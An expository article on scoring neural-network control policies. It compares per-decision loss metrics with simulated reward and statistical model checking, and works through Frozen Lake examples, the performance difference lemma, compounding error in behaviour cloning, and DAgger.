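# Evaluating learned policies: statistical model checking and simulation compared with loss-based metrics

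## Policies, expected reward and two ways to score a policy

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as which way a robot should step or whether a car should brake. Engineers now often train a neural network to serve as that rule. One way to score the network is to compare its individual choices with an expert's on a set of recorded situations and compute the average error. Another is to run it from start to finish many times and measure how much reward it collects or how often it fails. The same network can score well one way and badly the other. Statistical model checking (SMC) is a method of the second kind. It estimates quantities such as reward or failure rate from random simulated runs and gives a stated statistical guarantee for the estimate.

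### A game on ice

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. When the policy takes action a in state s, it earns R(s, a), and the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything that affects what happens next. In a version of Pac-Man where the ghosts cannot turn back, for example, the state must include each ghost's last move as well as its position.

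Frozen Lake is a much smaller game that researchers use to test learning algorithms. A robot has to cross a slippery grid to a target without falling into a hole. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the robot's position and the actions as the four compass directions. In that paper, the intended direction has weight 10 and each other direction has weight 1, except that the reverse of the intended direction and any direction blocked by a wall have weight 0. The probability of moving in a direction is its weight divided by the total. Once the robot enters a hole or reaches the target, it stays there. The only reward comes at the end, and it is 1 if the robot is on the target and 0 otherwise. The layouts are random 10 × 10 grids, and a game that is unfinished after 1,000 steps counts as a draw.

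So on open ice the robot goes where it aims with probability 10/12 and slides to either side with probability 1/12 each. With a wall on one side the figures are 10/11 and 1/11. With walls on both sides it cannot slip at all. (Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify what happens when the robot aims straight at a wall.)

Consider a cell right beside the target. The target lies to the east, a hole to the north, a wall to the south and open ice to the west. Three of the robot's actions then have these outcomes:

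| Robot aims | Lands on target | Falls into hole | Ends up one cell west |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0 |
| North | 1/12 | 10/12 | 1/12 |
| West | 0 | 1/11 | 10/11 |

### From a policy to an expected reward

The MDP alone does not determine how likely the robot is to fall from that cell, because the probability also depends on which row of the table is chosen. A policy, written π, makes that choice. In general, a policy may choose at random and may depend on the whole history, but Chakraborty and colleagues concentrate on memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state. A neural network can easily represent such a policy. It takes the state as input and outputs a number for each action, and the policy chooses the action with the highest number.

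Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, only chance. The result is a Markov chain, a process that jumps from state to state with known probabilities, and it is usual to call it the chain that the policy induces in the MDP. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy plays a in s, the chain's transition probabilities are

Pπ(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

If a policy always plays the same action in a state, the sum has a single term. For a policy that aims east in the cell above, only the first row of the table applies.

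A run is one execution of the policy from a start state, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return over a horizon of h steps is the total reward it collects, including any final reward F for the state in which it ends:

R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) + F(sₕ).

The expected reward of the policy from s₀ is the mean of this return over all runs of the induced chain, weighted by their probabilities. In Frozen Lake every return is 0 or 1, so the expected reward is the probability that the robot stands on the target after h steps. For Pac-Man, Chakraborty and colleagues subtract 1 for every step, add 10 for every food pill and 500 for clearing the grid, and subtract 500 for touching a ghost, which cancels the reward from fifty pills.

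The horizon is part of the definition. For example, a straight corridor of 99 cells, walled on both sides, could lead east to the cell in the table. If the robot starts at the west end with a policy that always aims east, it cannot slip in the corridor, so it reaches the cell in the table after 99 steps and can reach the target on the hundredth. The expected reward is 0 for h = 99 and 10/11 for every longer horizon. Because of such effects, the best policy can depend on how many steps remain, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues look for memoryless policies that do well at every sufficiently large h.

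Readers who know machine learning may expect a discount factor, which shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* that discounting is ubiquitous in machine learning, while undiscounted rewards are standard in verification. This difference matters when comparing numbers from the two fields, because an undiscounted return counts a crash at step 900 as heavily as a crash at step 9.

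### Scores for single decisions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a policy from an expert. Someone records the expert's decisions in many states, and a network learns to reproduce them by supervised learning. The expert can be a person or a program that decides well but slowly. Chakraborty and colleagues use two such programs. One computes the best action exactly, and the other, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many possible continuations before each move. Either may be too slow for real-time control, but a network that imitates it can choose an action in milliseconds.

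Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The learner acts in the MDP or in a simulator of it, observes the rewards, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. This approach can handle problems too large for exact methods, though Chakraborty and colleagues point out that it needs a lot of data and gives weaker guarantees. Since there are no expert decisions to compare against, the obvious score is the return itself. Behaviour cloning does have expert decisions, so it is tempting to score the network by comparing its decisions with the expert's one at a time.

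Three such grades are common, all averaged over a fixed test set held out from training. Action accuracy is the share of test states in which the network picks the expert's action. Cross-entropy also accounts for the network's confidence by averaging −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the expert's action. This term is about 0.01 when q is 0.99 and about 4.6 when q is 0.01. Mean squared error applies when the network learns a score for every action instead of a probability. It averages the squared differences between the network's scores and the expert's.

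None of these metrics measures how much a wrong decision lowers the expected reward. In the long corridor, a policy that aims north in the last cell and east everywhere else has 99% accuracy on a test set with one state per cell, but its expected reward is much lower than if it aimed east throughout. From the last cell, the robot falls into the hole with probability 10/12 and slides onto the target with probability 1/12. Otherwise it slides back west, returns, and tries again. Over a long horizon, its chance of success is 1/11, compared with 10/11 for the policy that always aims east.

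Mean squared error can take into account how much the choice of action matters if the expert's scores contain that information, as they do when each score is the expected reward that follows an action. Whether they still contain it during training depends largely on how the engineer prepares the data. Chakraborty and colleagues train with mean squared error and rescale the scores separately in each state, so that the worst action always gets 0 and the best always gets 1. They argue that this is enough to learn the policy because it preserves the order of the actions, and in their experiments it worked better than a single scale for all states. However, it also removes the information about how much the choice matters. If the two actions in one state are worth 0.80 and 0.81, and the two in another are worth 0.05 and 0.90, both pairs become 0 and 1 after rescaling. The loss then penalises the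 same numerical error equally in both states, although choosing the worse action lowers the expected reward by only 0.01 in the first and by 0.85 in the second.

These scores remain popular because they need only recorded decisions, not a simulator, and because they suit a field that developed around tasks in which one decision does not affect the next. Mazouni and colleagues observe that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls, such as classifying one image, and so leaves out the sequence of decisions that a policy makes.

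### Exact model checking and where it stops

If the expected reward is what counts, the ideal is to compute it. Exact probabilistic model checking does so numerically, from a formal description of the whole model. For a deterministic policy and a horizon of h steps the calculation runs backwards. Let V₀(s) = F(s), the reward for ending in s. Then, for one more remaining step at a time,

Vₖ₊₁(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σₛ′ P(s, π(s), s′) · Vₖ(s′).

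After h rounds, Vₕ(s₀) is the expected reward, with no sampling error. If each round takes the best action instead of π(s), the same procedure gives the highest expected reward any policy can reach. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, name PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as mature general-purpose tools. These tools can also check many properties other than reward, such as "the robot inspects all three sensors and never enters area X".

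The plain method stores a number for every state, which limits the size of the models it can handle. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the limit for such tools at about 10⁸ states. Frozen Lake is far below that, but their Pac-Man grid, only 21 cells by 9, has about 10¹⁶ states because every combination of positions and remaining pills is a separate state. At eight bytes per number, storing one value per state takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10⁸ states and 80 million gigabytes for 10¹⁶. Researchers call this growth the state-space explosion. They can sometimes avoid it by asking a narrower question. For example, whether Pac-Man survives does not depend on the pills, and leaving them out shrinks the model to about 10⁷ states. However, the smaller model cannot give the expected reward, which does depend on the pills.

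The figure of 10⁸ is a rule of thumb. On a typical PC, PRISM can normally handle 10⁷ to 10⁸ states with its default engine. In some case studies it has handled 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ with a symbolic engine, which stores the model as a compressed diagram and gains most where the model repeats itself. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) reports an extreme case in which PRISM solved a model with about 10²⁴ states. The model described 25 identical "dining philosophers", a textbook puzzle about processes that compete for shared resources. With 30 philosophers, PRISM ran out of memory. Tests in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) also showed that the performance of symbolic engines depends heavily on the structure of the model. The chain induced by a neural policy is unlikely to compress this well, because it contains the network's decision in every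 state the policy can reach, and nothing guarantees that those decisions follow a regular enough pattern.

### Simulation, and the claim to test

Simulation avoids the table of states. The program starts in s₀, feeds the state to the network, draws the next state at random from P, and repeats this for h steps. It records the return, discards the run and starts another. The average return over many runs estimates the expected reward. Memory use stays small however large the state space is. The formula for the number of runs depends on the required precision but not on the number of states.

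The policy has to be fixed before simulation. PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking* warns that random paths are not well defined for an MDP. If a user simulates one anyway, PRISM displays a warning and resolves the open choices uniformly at random, so the user is in effect evaluating a player that chooses its moves at random. Fixing a policy removes this problem. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that statistical methods work particularly well on Markov chains and over a finite time horizon, and a fixed policy with a horizon h meets both conditions.

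Budde and colleagues trace SMC to two original papers. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons used hypothesis testing to decide whether a property holds with probability at least θ. The user sets two error bounds, α for wrongly rejecting a true property and β for wrongly accepting a false one, and the procedure draws runs until it can decide. It only needs sample runs from the system. Two years later, Hérault and colleagues estimated the probability itself. In their method, the user chooses an error ε and the probability δ that the estimate is off by more than ε, and the number of runs is known in advance.

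In their comparison with PRISM, PRISM was faster with 20 philosophers, taking 137 seconds against 387 for simulation, but slower with 25, taking 2,470 seconds against 531. Simulation stored only one run at a time and handled 100 philosophers in a little over two hours, though its answer was accurate only to within 0.01. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) adds that the statistical approach has the advantage of uniformity, because it simulates and tests in every case, whereas the numerical algorithms differ with the class of system and the logic of the property.

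Chakraborty and colleagues apply these methods to learned policies. They argue that a policy can make the correct decision almost every time and still err at crucial moments, so the usual metric, loss on a test set, may be a poor predictor of the reward the policy will earn. They therefore evaluate their networks by simulated reward. The corridor example proves that such a gap between loss and reward is possible, but not that it occurs in networks trained in practice. Simulated reward is the better measure only if it is feasible to run enough simulations and the simulated world is close enough to the one in which the policy will act.

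## Why a policy can be almost always right and still fail

In the corridor, the robot lost most of its reward because of one bad choice in the last cell. Chakraborty and colleagues make the same argument for Frozen Lake in general. They imagine a learned policy that returns the expert's action in every state but one, where its action leads into a hole.

### One wrong cell in a thousand

Suppose a lake has 1,000 open cells and the test set contains each of them once. The network picks the expert's action in 999, so its action accuracy is 99.9%. The remaining cell lies on every route to the target and has a hole to the north, and there the network aims north. If the cells to the east and west are open, the robot falls in with probability 10/12 on each visit. It cannot reach the target without surviving its first visit, so its chance of success is at most 1/6, even if the rest of the lake is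 perfectly safe. (An expert that aims east in the same cell, with a wall to the south, slips into the hole with probability only 1/11.)

A different network picks the wrong action in 100 of the 1,000 cells, so its accuracy is 90%, but all 100 lie in a part of the lake that the robot never enters when it follows this network. In every cell the robot does reach, it acts as the expert would, so its runs have the same probabilities as the expert's and it loses no reward. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore mean picking the one that leads the robot into the hole.

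Cross-entropy can also rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose the network with the fatal cell gives the expert's action probability 0.01 in that cell and 0.99 in the other 999. Its average cross-entropy is about 0.015. A less confident network that gives the expert's action probability 0.98 in all 1,000 cells has a worse average, about 0.020, even though it gives the expert's action the highest probability in every cell.

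### Where the missing reward goes

The performance difference lemma gives the exact amount by which wrong decisions reduce a policy's expected reward. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) counts it among the most basic tools for analysing reinforcement learning. Kakade and Langford (2002) gave one of its first statements in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, according to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023). Their version is for discounted rewards. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, prove the lemma for a fixed horizon in a few lines, using only two definitions.

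Let Vᴱₖ(s) be the expert's expected reward from state s with k steps left. Let Qᴱₖ(s, a) be the expected reward if the next action is a and the expert makes every later choice:

Qᴱₖ(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · Vᴱₖ₋₁(s′).

This is the expert's action value for a. The difference Qᴱₖ(s, a) − Vᴱₖ(s) is the advantage of a, that is, how much better or worse it is to play a once than to follow the expert throughout. A learned policy π that plays π(s) therefore gives up

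cₖ(s) = Vᴱₖ(s) − Qᴱₖ(s, π(s)).

If the expert is optimal, this cost is never negative. Against a weaker expert it can be, because π may happen to choose better.

The lemma states that the whole gap in expected reward is the sum of these costs along the learned policy's own runs. With J for the expected reward from s₀ over h steps,

J(expert) − J(π) = mean over runs of π of [ cₕ(s₀) + cₕ₋₁(s₁) + … + c₁(sₕ₋₁) ].

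To prove it, let πₜ be the mixed policy that follows π for the first t steps and then hands over to the expert. So π₀ is the expert and πₕ is π itself, and the gap splits into h small differences:

J(expert) − J(π) = [J(π₀) − J(π₁)] + [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] + … + [J(πₕ₋₁) − J(πₕ)].

The policies πₜ and πₜ₊₁ both follow π for the first t steps, so they reach each state sₜ with the same probability. Both follow the expert from step t + 1 onwards. They differ only in the decision at sₜ, which the expert makes under πₜ and π makes under πₜ₊₁. The difference in expected reward is therefore the mean of cₕ₋ₜ(sₜ) over the states that π reaches after t steps. Adding up the h differences gives the lemma.

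The corridor provides a check. Over a long horizon, the expert, which always aims east, succeeds from the last cell with probability 10/11. If the robot aims north there once and the expert then takes over, it slides onto the target with probability 1/12. With probability 1/12 it slides west, where the expert still has a 10/11 chance. The action value of north is therefore 1/12 + 1/12 · 10/11 = 7/44, so aiming north on a visit lowers the success probability by 40/44 − 7/44 = 3/4. The learned policy visits the last cell 12/11 times per run on average, because one visit in twelve ends with the robot sliding back and returning. The total reduction is 12/11 · 3/4 = 9/11, the difference between the expert's 10/11 and the learned policy's 1/11.

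### What an average over test states leaves out

Over a long horizon, the number of steps left hardly affects the cost in examples like these, so the sum can run over states instead of steps. Let n(s) be the average number of times a run of π visits s. Let μ(s) be the share of the test set that consists of s, and let e(s) be the error there, which for accuracy is 1 if the action is wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

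lost reward = Σₛ n(s) · c(s), and test error = Σₛ μ(s) · e(s).

The two sums differ in both factors. The test error weights a state by how often it occurs in the test set, while the lost reward depends on how often the learned policy visits it. The factor e(s) measures how far the decision is from the expert's, and c(s) measures how much reward is lost through that difference. In the corridor, the last cell makes up 1% of the test set, but every run passes through it. In the lake, the 100 wrong cells that the robot never enters have n(s) = 0. A disagreement is also harmless when c(s) = 0. If two routes are equally good and the network chooses a different one from the expert, that turn counts against its accuracy but loses no reward.

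Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measured how much the harm from an error can vary between steps. They trained policies for simulated robot arms and scored each state by how much a small, deliberately harmful change to the action could hurt the outcome. In a cube-stacking task, making such changes at the 5% or so of steps with the highest scores cut the success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 points when the same share of steps was chosen at random. In a task where the robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, changing the actions at 10% of steps cut the success rate by 20 points at the highest-scoring steps and 1 point at random steps. The direction of the error also mattered. Random noise within the same size limit, applied at the high-scoring steps, cut the success rate by only 1 point in the stacking task and 3 in the hammer task.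 A metric that records only the size of each error would not capture most of these differences.

A low average cost can rule out a large loss of reward only if the test set contains every state the policy visits, and even then the guarantee can be weak. If the tester knows the true costs, none of which is negative, and averages them over the test set, the lost reward is at most that average times the largest value of n(s)/μ(s). In the corridor, the average cost is only 3/4 divided by 100 cells, or 0.0075, but the largest ratio is about 109, so the product is 0.82, the full 9/11. If the test set leaves out a state that the policy visits, the ratio is infinite and the average guarantees nothing. Kakade and Langford have a similar ratio in their bound on how far the policy from their training algorithm can be from the best one. Their ratio compares how often the best policy and the trained policy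 visit each state, and they call the underlying problem a "measure mismatch".

The lemma also has one term for every step, so the total can grow with the length of the run.

### Three things called a rare failure

"Rare failure" can refer to a state that seldom comes up, a decision that is seldom wrong, or a good decision that seldom turns out badly. A loss can detect some of these better than others.

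A state that seldom comes up has a small n(s). Suppose a driving policy always crashes at one kind of junction, and the junction appears in one run in 10,000. If the test set comes from 1,000 runs in which the expert meets the junction equally often, there is about a 90% chance that it contains no such junction. In that case, even a very low loss does not reflect the crash. If the junction appears once and each run has 100 decisions, it accounts for only one of 100,000 decisions in the test set. Choosing test states at random from the whole state space does not solve the problem. Chakraborty and colleagues point out, in discussing training data, that a random choice is unlikely to include the states with crucial decisions. Taking states from simulated runs gives a more realistic picture, but they add that the crucial states may be too rare for that to suffice. Simulated reward has the same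 weakness, since 1,000 simulated runs would also have about a 90% chance of missing the junction.

In the lake with one fatal cell, the policy rarely makes a wrong decision, but every run goes through that cell and at least five in six end in the hole. A handful of simulated runs would expose this failure. The loss includes the mistake only if the test set contains the cell, and even then it is 0.1% of the total, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

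A loss that compares the network with an optimal expert measures only mistakes, so it misses failures caused by bad luck after a good decision. From the cell beside the target, aiming east is the best choice, but it still ends in the hole one time in eleven. On one of the Frozen Lake layouts, Chakraborty and colleagues computed that even the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.827. A network that copied it perfectly would have 100% accuracy and fail to reach the target in about 17% of runs. Over all their random layouts, the optimal policy wins 93% of the time on average. (Some of the other 7% may come from layouts with no open route to the target, which random placement of walls and holes may not rule out.) Judging whether the robot is safe to send across the ice requires these figures, which a comparison with the expert's decisions doesn't provide.

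Given enough runs, simulated reward includes all three but doesn't separate them. An 80% success rate on the layout above might suggest a poor policy, even though the policy's own choices lowered the rate by less than 3 percentage points. To separate bad luck from bad decisions, Chakraborty and colleagues propose simulating the expert as well and comparing the two averages. The chance outcomes that even the expert cannot avoid then largely cancel out, leaving an estimate of the gap in the lemma.

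### Weighting errors by their cost

In principle, weighting each mistake by the reward it loses would correct the loss. The lemma gives the correct weights, c(s). Averaging c(s) over states from the learned policy's runs and multiplying by the number of steps gives exactly the lost reward. The difficulty is in obtaining the expert's action values and the states that the learned policy visits.

Ross and Bagnell, who developed a training method along these lines, give the example of a car that learns to drive near the edge of a cliff. Some methods train on states from the learner's own runs but count every disagreement with the expert equally. Such a method might teach the car to drive straight off the edge, because after that the expert keeps going straight and is very easy to imitate. Even a crude estimate of how bad it is to go over the cliff might prevent this.

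AggreVaTe estimates the costs by experiment. The learned policy drives until a randomly chosen moment, the program tries some action, and the expert drives for the rest of the run. The total cost from that action onwards is one estimate of its action value. After many such runs, the next policy learns to choose actions with a low expected cost, and the process repeats. Because the learned policy drives before each test, the tested states come from the distribution that policy produces.

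Ross and Bagnell warn that estimating the expert's future cost after one action in one state may take a whole run, whereas an expert that only names its preferred action can label every step. They expect the problem to be less serious in tasks such as parsing sentences, where a program can often compute this cost quickly. Recorded demonstrations usually do not help, because they do not show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

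The extra computation is even harder to justify for scoring a finished policy. To estimate one term of the lemma this way, the tester runs the learned policy up to some moment and then runs the expert twice from there, once after the learned policy's action and once after the expert's own. Letting the learned policy finish the run would have sampled its return directly. An exact solver can supply all the action values at once, as it can for Frozen Lake, but a model small enough for that is also small enough to compute the learned policy's expected reward exactly. The weighted loss does show where the policy loses reward, which is useful for fixing the policy.

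The breakdown needs care because it assumes that the expert handles everything that follows. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road along a cliff and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road without trouble, but no policy the learner can represent stays on it. Measured by the expert's action values, turning onto the narrow road adds no loss, and the whole loss comes from later steering errors. The total is correct, but a learner that trains on these losses will keep choosing the narrow road even though it cannot stay on it.

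### Using only recorded states

The lemma does not justify taking the expert's action values and averaging the losses in success probability over the states in the expert's recorded runs. This would take much less work, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the expert turns left at a fork and succeeds with probability 0.90. If the expert took the right-hand route, it would succeed with probability 0.89. The network turns right and later makes a mistake that leaves even the expert only a 0.09 chance of success. The two errors lower the probability of success by 0.01 and 0.80, so the network loses 0.81 in total. But the expert's runs contain the fork and nothing from the right-hand route, so the weighted loss on recorded states is 0.01.

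Another version of the lemma, which Ciftci and colleagues start from in the theoretical part of their paper, uses the expert's states. It swaps the roles of the two policies, so the gap becomes a sum over the states the expert visits. The term for each state is what the learned policy would gain if the expert made that one decision for it. In the corridor, the expert visits the last cell once. A single move east there, instead of north, raises the learned policy's chance of success from 1/11 to 10/11, and the gap is again 9/11. The recorded states are enough for this version, but the action values are those of the learned policy, and estimating them generally means running it. Both versions therefore need either the states or the action values to come from the learned policy's own behaviour.

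A simpler proposal is to score only the critical states. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a state as critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than some threshold. Whether a car speeds up a little hardly matters on an empty motorway, but it matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard. In the corridor, if we use the expert's action values and ignore directions blocked by walls, the difference is 0 in the ordinary cells and about 0.28 in the last one, so the rule picks out the right cell. However, it does not distinguish between mistakes in that cell, where aiming west lowers the value by 0.08 and aiming north lowers it by 0.75.

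A test of this kind also depends on which action values define "critical". Huang and colleagues use the policy's own learned values, because they want to show people which states the policy treats as important. If a car has not learned to stop at red lights, its list of critical states would omit them, and a test restricted to that list would miss the problem. Huang and colleagues expect a person to notice the omission. They tested this with 72 participants and the video game Pong, using lists of critical states with planted errors. Participants trusted the policy much less when the list showed it making a wrong move. When a critical state was missing, their trust ratings did not fall, although they tended to take over control somewhat more often.

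Ciftci and colleagues estimate how much harm a small error around the expert's action could do, rather than averaging over arbitrary actions. They train an adversary that disturbs the learned policy and a second network that predicts the outcome. This training took between 100,000 and a million simulator steps per task. They use the estimates as weights in behaviour cloning, which raised the average success rate over four simulated tasks from 48.5% with equal weights to 61.5%. Peg insertion did not improve (26% with equal weights, 25% with theirs), and they suggest that weighting helps only where the original policy makes its larger errors in critical states. They also prove that weights of this kind bound the lost reward under idealised conditions, but state that the proof does not cover the estimates their program learns.

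Weights that are easier to compute did much worse in the same experiment. Giving more weight to states where the gripper is close to the object, where precision should matter, reduced the average success rate to 2%. Weighting by the difference between the best and the average action, as in the definition by Huang and colleagues, gave 46%, slightly below equal weights. A plausible guess about which states matter can therefore do worse than equal weights, and the weighted loss alone would not reveal this. Ciftci and colleagues found it by running each trained policy 100 times and counting successes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also recommends running the full task in addition to measuring validation loss.

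## How errors add up over a run, and when a small loss is enough

Suppose a network picks the expert's action at 99% of steps and a run takes 300 steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, a run is free of mistakes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For 95% of runs to be free of mistakes, the error rate per step must fall to about 0.00017, or one mistake in 5,850 steps.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Real mistakes often come in clusters. A driving network might make a mistake at every step in thick fog and none otherwise. If 1% of runs take place in fog, its accuracy per step is still 99%, but 99% of its runs are free of mistakes. Dependence can also lead to more mistakes. When a car drifts towards the kerb, the network's input shows the road from an angle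 that was rare in its training data, so the network is more likely to steer wrongly again.

### From the expert's states to the learner's

Behaviour cloning trains and tests a network on states from the expert's runs. When the network is in control, its actions determine which states follow, and a mistake may lead to states the expert never visited. Researchers call the resulting growth of error over a run compounding error.

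*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video games in which learned controllers made mistakes that their training examples did not show how to recover from. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The controller that learned from it often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck. More recordings of the expert did not help, because they contained no such situations. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, more laps by a human driver did not reduce the number of times the learned controller fell off the track, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

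Errors can multiply even if the network is equally reliable at every step. In an example that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen, a program labels a sequence in which every correct label is the same as the one before. It copies the previous label with probability 0.99 and flips it with probability 0.01, independently at each step. On recorded data the previous label is always correct, so the error rate is 1%. When the program works alone, it reads its own previous label, so after one flip it keeps copying the wrong label until it flips again. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, derives the expected number of wrong labels, which is about m·h(h + 1)/2 for a small error rate m and a sequence of h labels. For 100 labels and m = 0.01, the exact formula gives an expected 29 wrong labels, compared with 1 on the recorded data.

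### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on this growth. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let mᴱ be the share of decisions in the expert's runs at which the network would choose a different action. Then

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ h² · mᴱ.

The proof considers the first step at which the network disagrees with the expert. Until then the network has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has reached each state with the same probability as the expert. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most mₜ, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. In the worst case, the network receives no reward from then on, while the expert would have received 1 at every step, so the total reward falls by at most h. Summing over all steps bounds the expected drop in reward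 by h · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₕ), which equals h · h · mᴱ.

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives an example that nearly reaches the bound. A run starts in state s₀. The expert's action leads to s₁, where the expert stays and earns 1 at each of the remaining h − 1 steps. The other action leads to s₂, where the reward is 0. The network takes the wrong action in s₀ with probability h·m, always agrees with the expert in s₁, and never leaves s₂. Since s₀ accounts for one step in h, the network's error rate on the expert's states is exactly m. Its behaviour in s₂ does not affect this rate, because the expert never goes there. The expected loss of reward is h·m · (h − 1). With h = 100 and m = 0.001, the network has 99.9% accuracy and loses on average 9.9 of the expert's 99 points. With h = 200 and the same accuracy, it loses on average 39.8 of 199.

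A given network's failure rate on this task does not depend on the length of the run. A network that makes a mistake in s₀ with probability 10% ends up in s₂ in 10% of runs, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. The example's 10% and 20% figures belong to different networks, because keeping m at 0.001 while h doubles requires doubling the probability of a mistake in s₀.

Part of the quadratic growth also comes from the scale of the reward, since a run with more steps can earn more. If the return of a run always lies within a range of width B, the same proof gives a bound of B · h · mᴱ. In Frozen Lake, where the return is 0 or 1, the bound is h · mᴱ, the expected number of disagreements in one of the expert's runs. At 99% accuracy and 300 steps this number is 3, so the bound guarantees nothing. At an error rate of 0.00017 over the same 300 steps, the bound guarantees that the network's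 success probability is at most about 5 percentage points below the expert's, regardless of how the mistakes depend on each other.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

If the trouble is that the expert never visits the states the network gets into, one remedy is to ask the expert about those states. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues developed for this. (Chakraborty and colleagues build their own training method, sharp DAgger, on it.) It works as follows:

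1. The expert performs some runs, and the program records each state with the expert's action.
2. A first policy learns to imitate these decisions.
3. The current policy performs new runs. The expert names the action it would have taken in each state, but the policy's own action determines what happens next.
4. The program adds these states and the expert's answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
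5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In one variant, the expert takes over at random steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never reach. This made a small difference in the Mario game. The average distance per stage was 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert handed over completely after the first round. A full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

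The bound for a policy trained this way uses mπ, the error rate on the states of the policy's own runs. By the performance difference lemma from the previous section, the lost reward is the sum of the costs of the policy's decisions along its own runs. The cost is zero wherever the policy agrees with the expert. If a wrong action never costs more than u, provided the expert takes over afterwards, then

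J(expert) − J(π) ≤ u · h · mπ.

This bound is linear in h if u stays the same as runs get longer, which is the case when the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. In the example with three states, suppose the expert would step from s₂ back to s₁. A wrong action in s₀ then loses only one point if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger would let the policy reach s₂, record the expert's action there and train on it. A policy that still made the first mistake in 10% of runs, but had learned to return, would lose 0.1 points on average instead of 9.9. If there is no way out of s₂, u is about h and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their guarantee is no better than that of behaviour cloning.

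The inequality is useful only if training produces a small mπ. Ross and colleagues prove this by treating each round as a move in a repeated game. In each round, the program chooses a policy, and the policy's loss is then measured on the states it reaches. Retraining on all data so far is a strategy called "follow the leader". For certain losses, its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. So if some available policy imitates the expert well on all the collected states, at least one policy in the sequence does nearly as well on the states from its own runs. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to u · h. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. Regularised linear controllers like those in the experiments can satisfy this, but the loss of a deep neural network generally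 does not.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the kart track. The benefit was much smaller in a handwriting task where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, DAgger gave 85.5%, and ignoring the previous letter gave 82%. Ross and colleagues note that only a small part of the input in this task depends on earlier guesses, so a wrong guess has a limited effect.

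Like the cost-weighted loss in the previous section, mπ takes more work to measure than the return, because it needs the same runs plus an expert to label every state.

### The case for log loss

Cross-entropy, also called log loss, has a property that makes it more informative about whole runs than its average suggests. If the network gives the expert's actions in a run the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₕ, the losses add up to

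−ln q₁ − ln q₂ − … − ln qₕ = −ln(q₁ · q₂ · … · qₕ).

The product is the probability that a policy which draws its actions from these probabilities would make all the same choices as the expert, given the same luck. Let L be the mean of this total over the expert's runs, that is, h times the average log loss per decision. If the expert is deterministic, the policy copies it from start to finish with probability at least exp(−L). This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the mean of an exponential is at least the exponential of the mean. The policy can lose reward only in the other runs, and at most B in each, so

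J(expert) − J(π) ≤ B · (1 − exp(−L)).

For a 300-step task, an average log loss of 0.01 gives L = 3, and under the bound the policy can lose up to 95% of B. An average of 0.00017 lowers this to 5%. These percentages match those at the start of the section, but they no longer depend on assuming independence. A policy that always plays its most probable action has a slightly weaker guarantee. It can disagree with the expert only where q is at most 1/2, and each disagreement adds at least ln 2 to the total log loss, so the policy loses at most B · L/ln 2, or about 1.44 · B · L.

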